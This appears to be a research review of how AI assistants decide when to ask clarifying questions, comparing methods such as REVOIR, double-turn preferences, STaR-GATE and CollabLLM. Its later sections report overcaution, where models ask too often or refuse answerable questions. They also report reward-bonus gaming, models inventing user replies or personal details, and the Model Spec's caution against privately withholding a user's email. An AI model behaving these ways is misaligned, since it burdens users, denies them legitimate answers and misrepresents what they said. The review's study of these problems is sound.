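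In ordinary RLHF, the policy maximises the reward model's score as if that score were what the user wanted. In an assistance game, the assistant is uncertain about the reward and treats each of the user's messages as evidence about it. A question is worth asking only if the answer improves the result enough to justify the user's effort in answering.

The framework assumes that users know what they want and can express it, but many of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed struggled to say what was wrong with an answer. When people explained a vague description to AttriFy, they made it vaguer almost as often as they made it clearer. Such users may find it easier to react to a draft than to answer a question.

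### What a question is worth

Let b be the assistant's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each intent, and let b<sub>a</sub> be its belief after hearing answer a. Write Ḡ(x, b) for the expected result of action x under belief b. The value of information of a question q is then

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_x \bar G(x,b_a)\Big] - \max_x \bar G(x,b)$$

The first term is the expected result if the assistant chooses its action after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected result if it chooses now. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the name for the first term alone, which leads to the same decisions. The difference can't be negative if the assistant's beliefs are sound, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. The difference is zero when no possible answer would change the action.

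Expected information gain leaves out the action and measures only how much the answer should reduce uncertainty:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[H(b_a)\big], \qquad H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the tenant in the lease example is about to sign and a 30% chance that they are about to leave. It also thinks the tenant is equally likely to be the user's friend or relative, which doesn't affect the summary. Asking about the relationship would gain 1 bit of information, while asking about signing or leaving would gain 0.88 bits, so an assistant that maximises information gain asks about the relationship. If a summary for the right kind of tenant is worth 1 and one for the wrong kind is worth 0, the value of information is 0 for asking about the relationship and 0.3 for asking about signing or leaving.

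A practical advantage of information gain is that the assistant doesn't need to estimate how good each possible result would be. It also works well when the task is to identify the user's intent from a fixed list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method. If the reward for acting is the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the true intent, and there is no penalty for sending messages, the advantage of asking over acting equals the expected information gain.

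### The same uncertainty in three situations

Suppose the probabilities are still 70% and 30%, the user always answers questions accurately, and asking one reduces the value of the result by 0.1. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The value of acting immediately depends on what the assistant is about to do.

If the model emails the summary straight to the tenant, the exchange is over, and acting is worth 0.7. If it shows the summary to the user, who can ask for a mistake to be corrected, and the correction lowers the value by 0.2, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94. If it goes on to sign the lease for the tenant, and signing for someone who wants to leave has a value of −5, acting is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

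| What the assistant is about to do | Acting now | Asking first | Ask if the likelier intent has a probability below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the summary, with no second chance | 0.70 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Show a draft that the user can correct | 0.94 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Sign the lease | −0.80 | 0.90 | 98% |

The uncertainty is 0.88 bits in every row, so a rule that asks whenever uncertainty exceeds a fixed level must treat all three situations the same. The last column gives the threshold each situation needs. When the user can correct a draft, asking is never better than acting, because the more likely of two intents always has a probability of at least 50%.

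Fixed thresholds are still in use. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. An entropy of 0.45 or more counts as a sign that the request needs a clarifying question, whatever the request is about. If seven models out of ten gave one answer and three gave another, the entropy would be about 0.61 with natural logarithms, so this test would favour a question in all three situations. The method also has a reasoning model judge whether the request lacks essential information, and another model settles any conflict. These checks don't measure how much harm a mistake would do. That may be good enough for requests such as "Recommend some coffee shops", where a poor answer does little harm, but it is risky for an agent that signs leases.

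The case for acting first also depends on the user noticing mistakes. In the second row, acting beats asking only if the user catches more than 83% of the wrong drafts. If they catch half, acting is worth 0.82. A tenant about to leave would probably realize that a summary about signing was wrong, but would find it harder to see that a correct-looking notice clause applies only to the landlord.

A question can also be more useful to a trainer than to the user. When the lease user says "too long", the model can quickly produce a shorter draft and let the user object, so a question has little value within the conversation. The answer could still teach the trainer how to label the first summary, but the user's reward in the assistance game doesn't include that benefit. A developer who asks for that purpose gives users extra work.

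### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned this reasoning into REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a method published in September 2026. It requires no training. For question answering, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five possible intents and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores to add up to one and uses them as weights.
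2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each intent. The weighted average is the immediate value of acting.
3. The model drafts five questions. For each question, it plays the user under each intent in turn and writes the reply that this user would give. After each simulated reply, it revises the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that too.
4. If the user can correct an answer, the model simulates corrections in the same way and adds their expected value to the value of acting.
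5. REVOIR subtracts the costs. It asks the best question if doing so is worth more than acting, and otherwise gives its answer.

The model writes out its scores because the probabilities it assigns to a text also depend on irrelevant features such as typos and length. The penalty for a message is zero up to a word limit set by the user, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. For example, with a 50-word limit, a question that needs a 75-word reply has a penalty of 0.5.

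Suppose there are only two intents, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and no message is long enough to be penalized. A summary for the right tenant scores 0.9 and one for the wrong tenant scores 0. The expected score is 0.63 for acting and 0.90 for asking, so if its answer will be final, REVOIR asks.

If the user can correct the answer, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 0.3, which is one minus the largest weight. It multiplies this by the value of the corrected answer and adds the result, 0.27, to the value of acting. Acting is now worth 0.90, the same as asking. REVOIR asks only when asking is strictly better, so it writes the summary.

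The shortcut for estimating corrections overestimates the value of acting if wrong answers receive partial credit. If the wrong summary scored 0.2, the estimated value of acting would rise to 0.96, even though a user who rejected that summary would get nothing from it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that answers bad enough to need correcting score close to zero, which would keep the overestimate small.

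### Results on questions and household tasks

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions that each have several valid answers, depending on what the user meant. One language model simulated the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores for the smallest model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, each with the average number of questions the model asked, or of questions and user corrections combined.

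| Method | Final answer: questions | Final answer: score | Correctable answer: questions and corrections | Correctable answer: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, low word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, high word limits | 5.2 | 0.550 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| Information gain, low word limits | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, high word limits | 8.2 | 0.529 | 9.3 | 0.556 |
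| Fixed uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct (reasoning in text, then asking or acting) | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

A model that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619, which left little room for any method to stand out. REVOIR's main advantage with this model is needing fewer questions. With low word limits, it scored about the same as ReAct but asked half as many questions when answers were final. When users could correct answers, REVOIR with high word limits reduced its questions from 5.2 to 2.4 and relied on corrections for the rest. None of the other methods reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

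When answers were final, generating 20 ReAct responses and choosing among them by vote and then by score was more accurate (0.564) than REVOIR at any word limit. This took about 74,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 11,000 to 22,000 for REVOIR and under 3,000 for a single ReAct run. But with larger models, including GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct.

Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason didn't make it ask more questions. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few, and its scores rose only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it has understood the question.

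The second test, ADAPT, gives an agent cooking tasks in a simulated home with more than 230 objects. The agent doesn't know the user's preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and its score is the share of them it satisfies. All methods in the table used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |
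| REVOIR, no examples, new users | 49.5% |
| REVOIR, no examples, familiar users | 51.5% |
| REVOIR, with examples, new users | 56.0% |
| REVOIR, with examples, familiar users | 58.8% |

REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it matched an agent that always asked, while using about one-eleventh as many questions. The comparison on new users is the fairest, because the examples included the familiar users' preferences. These figures are also for the best of several ways of updating the weights. Still, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned model without the examples, so seeing other users' preferences doesn't fully explain its lead.

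REVOIR evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful together. Suppose a general lease summary is worth 0.6 to anyone. A tailored one is worth 1 if it fits both the reader (a tenant or an adviser) and the situation (signing or leaving), and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally likely, one answer raises the expected value of a tailored summary to only 0.5, so the assistant would still write the general one and the question has no value. Two answers would raise the tailored summary's value to 1, or 0.8 after subtracting 0.1 for each question. REVOIR would ask neither question, while an assistant that maximised information gain might ask both because each answer provides a full bit of information.

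The users in both tests were language models, so the results depend on how realistically those models behave. In one check, the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR wasn't designed for such replies, but it still scored highest when answers were final. In another check, people took the user's role in logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them, given the meaning they were assigned. They accepted six answers that the simulated user had rejected and that conflicted with that meaning. The sample is small and the people were role-playing, but the result suggests that real users may miss some of the mistakes they would need to correct when a model acts first.

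### Answering several readings at once

An assistant can also answer more than one reading in the same reply. For the lease, it could write one paragraph for a tenant about to sign and another for a tenant about to leave. If having to read the extra paragraph lowers the reply's value to the user by 0.05, to 0.95, this reply is better than both asking and acting in the first two situations above. If it lowers the value by 0.15, asking is better. The assistant can't cover both readings in the third situation, because it can't both sign the lease and leave it unsigned.

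Saparina and Lapata trained a model to reply in this way in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. One of their test questions, "What is his name?", refers to a passage about the singer Hilary Duff, her husband and her son. The model should give two interpretations, each with its own answer: Mike Comrie for the husband and Luca for the son. It can give up to five interpretations, and the researchers suggest that asking the user to clarify may be better when there are more than five.

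The training data contain only valid answers, without any description of the interpretations behind them. A program matches the model's answers 𝒫 one-to-one with the valid answers 𝒜, choosing the matching M with the highest total similarity. The reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{(p,a)\in M} \text{sim}(p,a), \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(p,a)\in M} \text{sim}(p,a)$$

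For the question about the name, giving only "Mike Comrie" earns a reward of 0.5, and adding "Luca" raises it to 1. Adding three wrong names as well would leave it at 1. If the question had only one valid answer, giving that answer along with a wrong one would earn 0.5.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about a passage and to write database queries.

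| Training | Ambiguous passage questions: found every valid answer | Ambiguous database requests: found every valid answer | Clear passage questions: share of answers correct | Clear database requests: share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 0.8% | 52.0% | 42.4% |
| None, prompted to list interpretations | 45.5% | 3.8% | 40.6% | 18.8% |
| SFT on the valid answers | 20.3% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 73.4% |
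| Reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 74.1% | 40.7% | 74.7% |

Reinforcement learning worked well for database requests, where a program can run each query and compare the results. On a different set of ambiguous requests, the model trained this way found every valid answer 49.1% of the time, compared with 21.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the valid answers.

On clear passage questions, fewer than half of the trained model's answers were correct on average, because it often offered unnecessary alternatives. Saparina and Lapata trained it on three ambiguous questions for every clear one, and the reward for ambiguous questions doesn't penalise extra answers. But 88% of the passage questions in the test set were clear, so a user would often have to read through several answers when one was enough. They argue that in safety-critical uses this is better than silently choosing one interpretation,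 and their argument is reasonable if the user reads all the answers.

They also compared their model with ACT, a system that learns to ask a clarifying question and answer after the user replies. Their model's answers were 83.0% similar to the correct ones, compared with 75.1% for ACT. They conclude that listing interpretations is more effective than asking, but the two systems started from different language models, and the score doesn't account for the extra answers the user has to read. Training the same model both ways and counting the words the user has to read and write would give a fairer comparison.

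REVOIR's tests had a similar problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with some reasoning, outscored every method that could ask questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from five versions of the story. The judge didn't penalise length or answers to unintended interpretations, as long as the reply stayed on topic. That favoured listing several answers over asking a question, as did the judging prompt that Zhang and colleagues tested.

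### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company's models should behave. The February 2025 version included a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Guidelines are the Spec's weakest kind of rule, and context alone can override them.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the new guidance on unclear requests. The model should cover the possible meanings in its answer if it can. It should check with people when it expects they might not stand by a request on reflection, or when a new opportunity they might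 want to take comes up. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

This guidance fits the worked example fairly well, since it recommends covering several readings where possible and checking when the user might regret the result. But it gives no way to weigh the user's time against the risk of a mistake. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which make them little help to the model in difficult cases. A draft that the user can correct with some effort is one such case, because a small change in the effort required can reverse the decision.

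The revised Spec also encourages models to use past chats and memories, which can make a question unnecessary. If the user has mentioned that their brother is moving out, the assistant can write the summary for a departing tenant without asking. The Spec warns against generalising too far from this context or letting it override the details of a request.

The Spec is stricter than an assistance game on one point. An assistant that maximises expected reward will act once it is confident enough about what the user would want, but the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Even a 99% chance of regret gives the model a reason to raise the matter but doesn't allow it to hold the email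 back.

OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), so the Spec is a better guide to the company's aims than to how often its models ask clarifying questions. Anthropic also publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action.

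## Training a model to ask clarifying questions

REVOIR simulates conversations before each reply to decide whether to ask a question. A trained model could make that decision without the simulations. But training can easily teach the wrong habit, and the fine-tuned model that REVOIR outscored on household tasks asked many more questions than REVOIR did, with less benefit.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

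In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared whether models recognize ambiguous questions with how they respond to them. They took 1,000 questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries in which annotators marked those with more than one valid answer. Ten models answered the questions, and an LLM judge marked whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate test, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows results for five of the models.

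| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o recognised four in five ambiguous questions but asked a clarifying question about one in 200. No model asked about more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is real, but the second column suggests that the models are worse at recognising ambiguity than the paper's title implies. GPT-4o called most of the clear questions ambiguous, so a version that asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous would pester users with unnecessary questions.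 The first test also called for a direct answer, which may have discouraged questions, and it counted a reply that covered several readings as an ordinary answer.

Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they made six of the ten models worse at recognising ambiguity. GPT-4o's recognition rate fell from 80.3% to 62.4%. None of the models asked for clarification on ambiguous questions more often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. A passage containing an answer seems to make a question look answerable, even if the passage answers only one reading. The same could happen when a model finds a notice clause in a lease and doesn't check whose notice it covers.

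These are older models, but newer work finds that giving a model an explicit option to ask doesn't solve the problem. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which object a speaker means. Without training, it asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for never asking.

### Why training might discourage questions

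In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that models guess instead of asking because of how annotators compare replies. An annotator usually sees a conversation and two possible next turns. A confident guess looks more complete than a question, so the annotator may choose the guess without seeing what the question would have led to. Su and Cardie also attribute the problem to the rewards used in training, but they don't test the idea.

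There is some indirect evidence that preference data is biased against clarifying questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found that preference training with PPO or DPO made a model less likely to ask clarifying questions or make similar moves than supervised fine-tuning alone. But the model with only supervised fine-tuning asked for clarification just 2.24% of the time, so the example answers it was trained on are probably also part of the cause. *Diverging Preferences* found that LLM judges can have the same bias.

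None of these studies directly tested how much the labelling method contributes to a model guessing instead of asking. Such a test would have the same annotators compare the same clarifying questions and guessed answers twice, first before seeing any more of the conversation, then after answering the question and reading the model's next reply. Researchers would then train one copy of the model on each set of labels and compare how often the two copies ask questions.

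### Judging a question by what it leads to

Zhang and colleagues propose double-turn preferences, which are labels given after the user has answered the question and seen the model's next reply. They designed the method for human annotators but tested it with simulated ones. For a request x with k acceptable answers y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>k</sub>, it works as follows:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
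2. The method creates one simulated user for each acceptable answer. A small language model plays each user and writes a reply a<sub>i</sub> to each question q.
3. An answering model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives its answer ŷ<sub>i</sub>.
4. Each question is worth the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer ŷ is worth the share of users who expected that answer.
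5. The method ranks all seven replies, putting the direct answer first in a tie, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

The two scores are

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i], \qquad S(\hat y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat y = y_i]$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a user asks how long the notice period is in a lease that sets three. A departing tenant must give one month, a landlord must normally give two months, and a landlord owed rent need give only two weeks. If the three readings are equally common, the possible replies score as follows:

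| Model's first reply | Tenant leaving | Landlord ending the lease | Landlord owed rent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One month." | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |
| "Is the tenant leaving, is the landlord ending the lease, or is rent overdue?" | Right | Right | Right | 1 |
| "Is the tenant or the landlord giving notice?" | Right | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
| "Is this a flat or a house?" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |

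The question that separates all three readings ranks first. After asking about flats and houses, the model would still have to guess "one month", so that question ties with the direct answer, and the tie goes to the direct answer. An annotator who assumed the tenant was leaving and compared only the first replies would probably have chosen "One month" over every question.

The method accounts for the user's time only through the tie rule. If 95% of real users mean the tenant's notice period and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, answering directly scores 0.95 and asking scores 0.90, so the model should answer. Double-turn labels would still favour the question, because each acceptable answer gets one simulated user, however rare that answer is. A trainer could correct this by weighting the simulated users by how common their readings are and subtracting a penalty from each question's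 score.

### How well double-turn training works

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. GPT-4 simulated the users. The score is F1, which combines the share of expected answers that the model found with the share of its answers that were right. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

| Training | Model turns | F1, clear questions | F1, ambiguous questions | F1, all |
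|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, SFT only | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, ordinary reward model | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Asks or answers, SFT only | 1.40 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 28.2 |
| Asks or answers, double-turn preferences | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

When models had to ask a question every time, double-turn training beat an ordinary reward model by 5.6 points for one model and by 4.5 and 4.4 points for the other two. The reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, but for Llama 3 the questions it selected were no better than those from SFT alone. This supports the claim that such comparisons are a poor guide to which questions are useful. It doesn't show that they cause models to avoid asking, because every model in this comparison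 had to ask.

The scores probably overstate the benefit to real users. When GPT-4 played the user, it had the expected answer, which someone looking up a fact usually doesn't. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Asking clarifying questions raised Llama 3's score by 11.7 points on clear questions and 12.5 on ambiguous ones. If asking had only established what the user meant, it should have helped much less on the clear questions, which had just one meaning. Zhang and colleagues see the gain on clear questions as an extra benefit of asking.

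Models had more trouble learning when to ask a clarifying question than what to ask. The paper reports a 3-point gain in the accuracy of decisions about when to ask, but the gain varies by measure. The Llama 2 version was better than chance at answering directly when its answer would be right and the question was clear (61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random decisions). Its decisions matched human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions and 59.0% for a separately trained classifier. When the researchers made it ask equally often but at random, its F1 fell only from 24.3 to 23.4.

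The models that always asked also used a second model to write the final answer. Merging the two into one lowered F1 by 1.9 to 4.1 points. The method allows only one question, and the tests covered only short factual answers.

### STaR-GATE: learning from the best conversations

Requests such as "Can you recommend me a good book to read" have no short correct answer to check a response against. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) handles them with three models. A Roleplayer plays a user with a written persona, such as a bistro owner from Kansas who loves indie music. The Questioner, the model being trained, doesn't see the persona and must ask about it. An Oracle (GPT-4) sees the persona and writes an ideal answer g to the task t.

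For each pairing of a task and a persona, the Questioner holds ten conversations of up to three questions. The method keeps the conversation s that makes the ideal answer most probable under the original, untrained Questioner:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; \log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the Questioner to ask the questions in the chosen conversations. The researchers built 25,500 combinations of task, persona and ideal answer. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of test tasks. When two other language models played the user, the win rate peaked at 65% and 62%, so the Questioner had partly adapted to one Roleplayer's habits.

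Much of the gain came from making better use of the users' replies. In one test, the original model wrote both answers, one after a conversation led by the trained Questioner and one after a conversation it led itself. The answer that followed the trained Questioner's conversation was better only 57% of the time after two rounds, and 50% after three.

Zhang and colleagues also tried STaR-GATE's scoring rule, which rewards questions that make the expected answer more probable. It did nearly as well as double-turn scoring with Llama 3 (35.9 against 36.5) but much worse with Llama 2 (27.2 against 32.8). Checking whether the final answer is right seems safer when there is a right answer. STaR-GATE suits open-ended requests better, but it doesn't compare asking a question with answering directly, so a model can't learn from it when to ask.

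### CollabLLM: rewarding the rest of the conversation

A question about a long document may pay off only several turns later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply m by the expected quality of the conversation that follows:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\,1) + R_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

R<sub>task</sub> measures the final result, such as whether the code works. The middle term penalizes long conversations. R<sub>judge</sub> is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation is. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user for a few turns to generate possible continuations of the conversation, and the method averages their scores.

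Suppose a model can either write a full-page lease summary at once or first ask what the tenant needs. If it writes the summary and two rounds of corrections follow, it might score 0.6 for the result, lose 0.4 for length and gain 0.5 from the judge, for a total of 0.7. If it asks and then writes a good half-page summary, it might score 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.4. A reward based only on the first reply would probably favor writing the summary at once, because a reply that asks a question contains no summary.

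In a programming example from Wu and colleagues, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. One reply gave code that made several unrequested assumptions, such as removing common words, and the other asked about them. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the code higher, a reward for task success gave both replies zero, and the forward-looking reward scored the question clearly higher. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and the amount of computation.

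The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with the same model prompted to ask follow-up questions. In simulated conversations, the best trained version solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and passed 13.0% of coding tests, compared with 11.0%. These are gains of 4 and 2 percentage points, whereas the paper's average improvement of 18.5% is relative. In document editing, an LLM judge rated the trained model's interactivity 92 out of 100, compared with 62 for the prompted model, but the training had rewarded interactivity directly.

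Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with real people, which few studies in this field do. Each of 201 online workers wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the untrained model or the prompted model. The paper reports that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%. CollabLLM users finished 10.4% sooner than those with the untrained model and 15.6% sooner than those with the prompted one. Some said its questions raised things they hadn't considered, but one complained of having to repeat information. A user of the prompted model said that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

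The study required conversations of at least eight turns, which favours an assistant that uses a long exchange well. Without that minimum, someone who wanted a quick answer might have left after the first question. Participants also rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would have found them better.

### Small question writers and household agents

A developer can also train a small separate model to check each request and write a clarifying question when one is needed. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, did this for assistants that look up documents before answering. They collected 3,892 conversations, each ending in a user question that was ambiguous, plainly clear, or clear despite looking ambiguous. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" looks ambiguous but is clear if the user has just said they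 work in the Northeast division.

The fine-tuned model has 3 billion parameters. The other models worked from a prompt explaining when and how to ask.

| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Didn't ask when plainly clear | Didn't ask when clear but ambiguous-looking | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, prompted | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
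| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o missed about half of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification on about half of the questions that only looked ambiguous. The fine-tuned model avoided both mistakes and wrote more complete clarifying questions. When a question had two or three possible meanings, it learned to answer each one briefly and then ask which the user meant.

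The test favoured the fine-tuned model, because its training examples came from the same process as the test examples. The researchers also built the misleading examples from questions that another language model had produced as ambiguous but that were not, so these were probably harder for language models than everyday questions. Still, a second fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model was 92.6% accurate on banking conversations and 90.2% accurate on telecoms conversations, neither of which was in its training data.

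*Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to write clarifying questions about software tasks, using four equally weighted criteria. The questions should not ask for information already in the request, and they should be specific to the task, answerable by the user, and about details that affect success. Answerability is easy to overlook because a simulated user who has read the full specification can answer questions that a real user can't.

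Robots need to combine questions with actions. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained an agent to fetch objects in simulated homes. Asked to bring "the cup" in a home with several cups, it can search the rooms and ask yes-or-no questions about colour, size or place. At each step its reward is

$$r_t = r_1\mathbf{1}_{\text{success}} + r_2\mathbf{1}_{\text{subgoal}} + r_3\mathbf{1}_{\text{useful question}} - r_4\mathbf{1}_{\text{over budget}} - r_5$$

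The last term is a small penalty for each step. A language model given full information about the home determines in advance which questions would help identify the object.

The trained agent succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in unfamiliar homes, and in 65.2% when the tasks also needed more questions than those in training. An agent that learned from example runs succeeded in 48.2% and 34.1%, respectively. An agent rewarded only for success never succeeded, probably because it almost never completed a task by chance during training and so had nothing to learn from. Adding rewards for intermediate steps, but not for questions, raised success in unfamiliar homes to only 34.9%. Double-turn training can rely on the final answer alone because its conversations are short.

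### When a model asks too often

The household agent asked about 2.6 times as many questions as it needed in unfamiliar homes, although its reward penalized exceeding a budget. CollabLLM also asks unnecessary questions. On a test of questions about passages, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the untrained model, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. If asking about a clear question is as bad as not asking about an ambiguous one, CollabLLM makes more correct decisions than the untrained model only when at least a third of the questions are ambiguous. Its reward may be partly responsible, since a lively conversation can raise the reward as much as a correct result.

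A simple calculation shows how a bonus for questions goes wrong. Suppose a direct answer is right with probability p and earns 1 if it is right. A question always leads to the right answer, costs the user c and earns a bonus b. The model should then ask whenever

$$p < 1 - c + b$$

With a penalty of c = 0.1 for asking and no bonus, the model asks when it is less than 90% sure. A bonus of 0.2 raises the threshold to 110%, so the model asks even when it is certain. Any bonus larger than the penalty has this effect.

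One remedy is to give the bonus only when the request is ambiguous. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one reward for the decision to ask and another for how much the user's reply helps. With only the reward for the final answer, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of ambiguous questions and 3.5% of clear ones. Without the reward for deciding, it asked less often than with both rewards, and about twice as many of its questions failed. Sometimes it wrote a question and then made up the user's reply.

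Another remedy is to charge for questions. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains a coding model to earn the highest reward it can while asking no more than d questions per task on average. In the standard form of this method, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big)$$

where C is the number of questions. The price λ rises while the model exceeds its budget and falls when it asks less. Because the limit applies to the average, the model can spend several questions on a vague task and none on a clear one. The method counts every separate question, so packing five into one message doesn't help. Without a charge of some kind, a model can look successful and still be tiresome. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), one reasoning model had a fairly high success rate but a strongly negative reward, because it took too many turns.

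Including clear examples in training matters as much as the penalty for asking, especially clear examples that look ambiguous. When He and colleagues removed these from training, their second model's accuracy on such examples fell from 87.3% to 35.4%. The share of ambiguous questions it caught rose from 84.6% to 97.1%, so the model would have appeared to improve on a test containing only ambiguous questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found a similar effect in models that learn to decline unanswerable questions. With no penalty for declining answerable questions, the model did best on the unanswerable ones but refused many that it could have answered.

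The training data also need final answers. When Andukuri and colleagues trained their Questioner on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking them. They fixed this by adding the model's own answers to the end of each conversation. When they used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model learned to invent personal details about the user, because those answers contained details the user had never mentioned.

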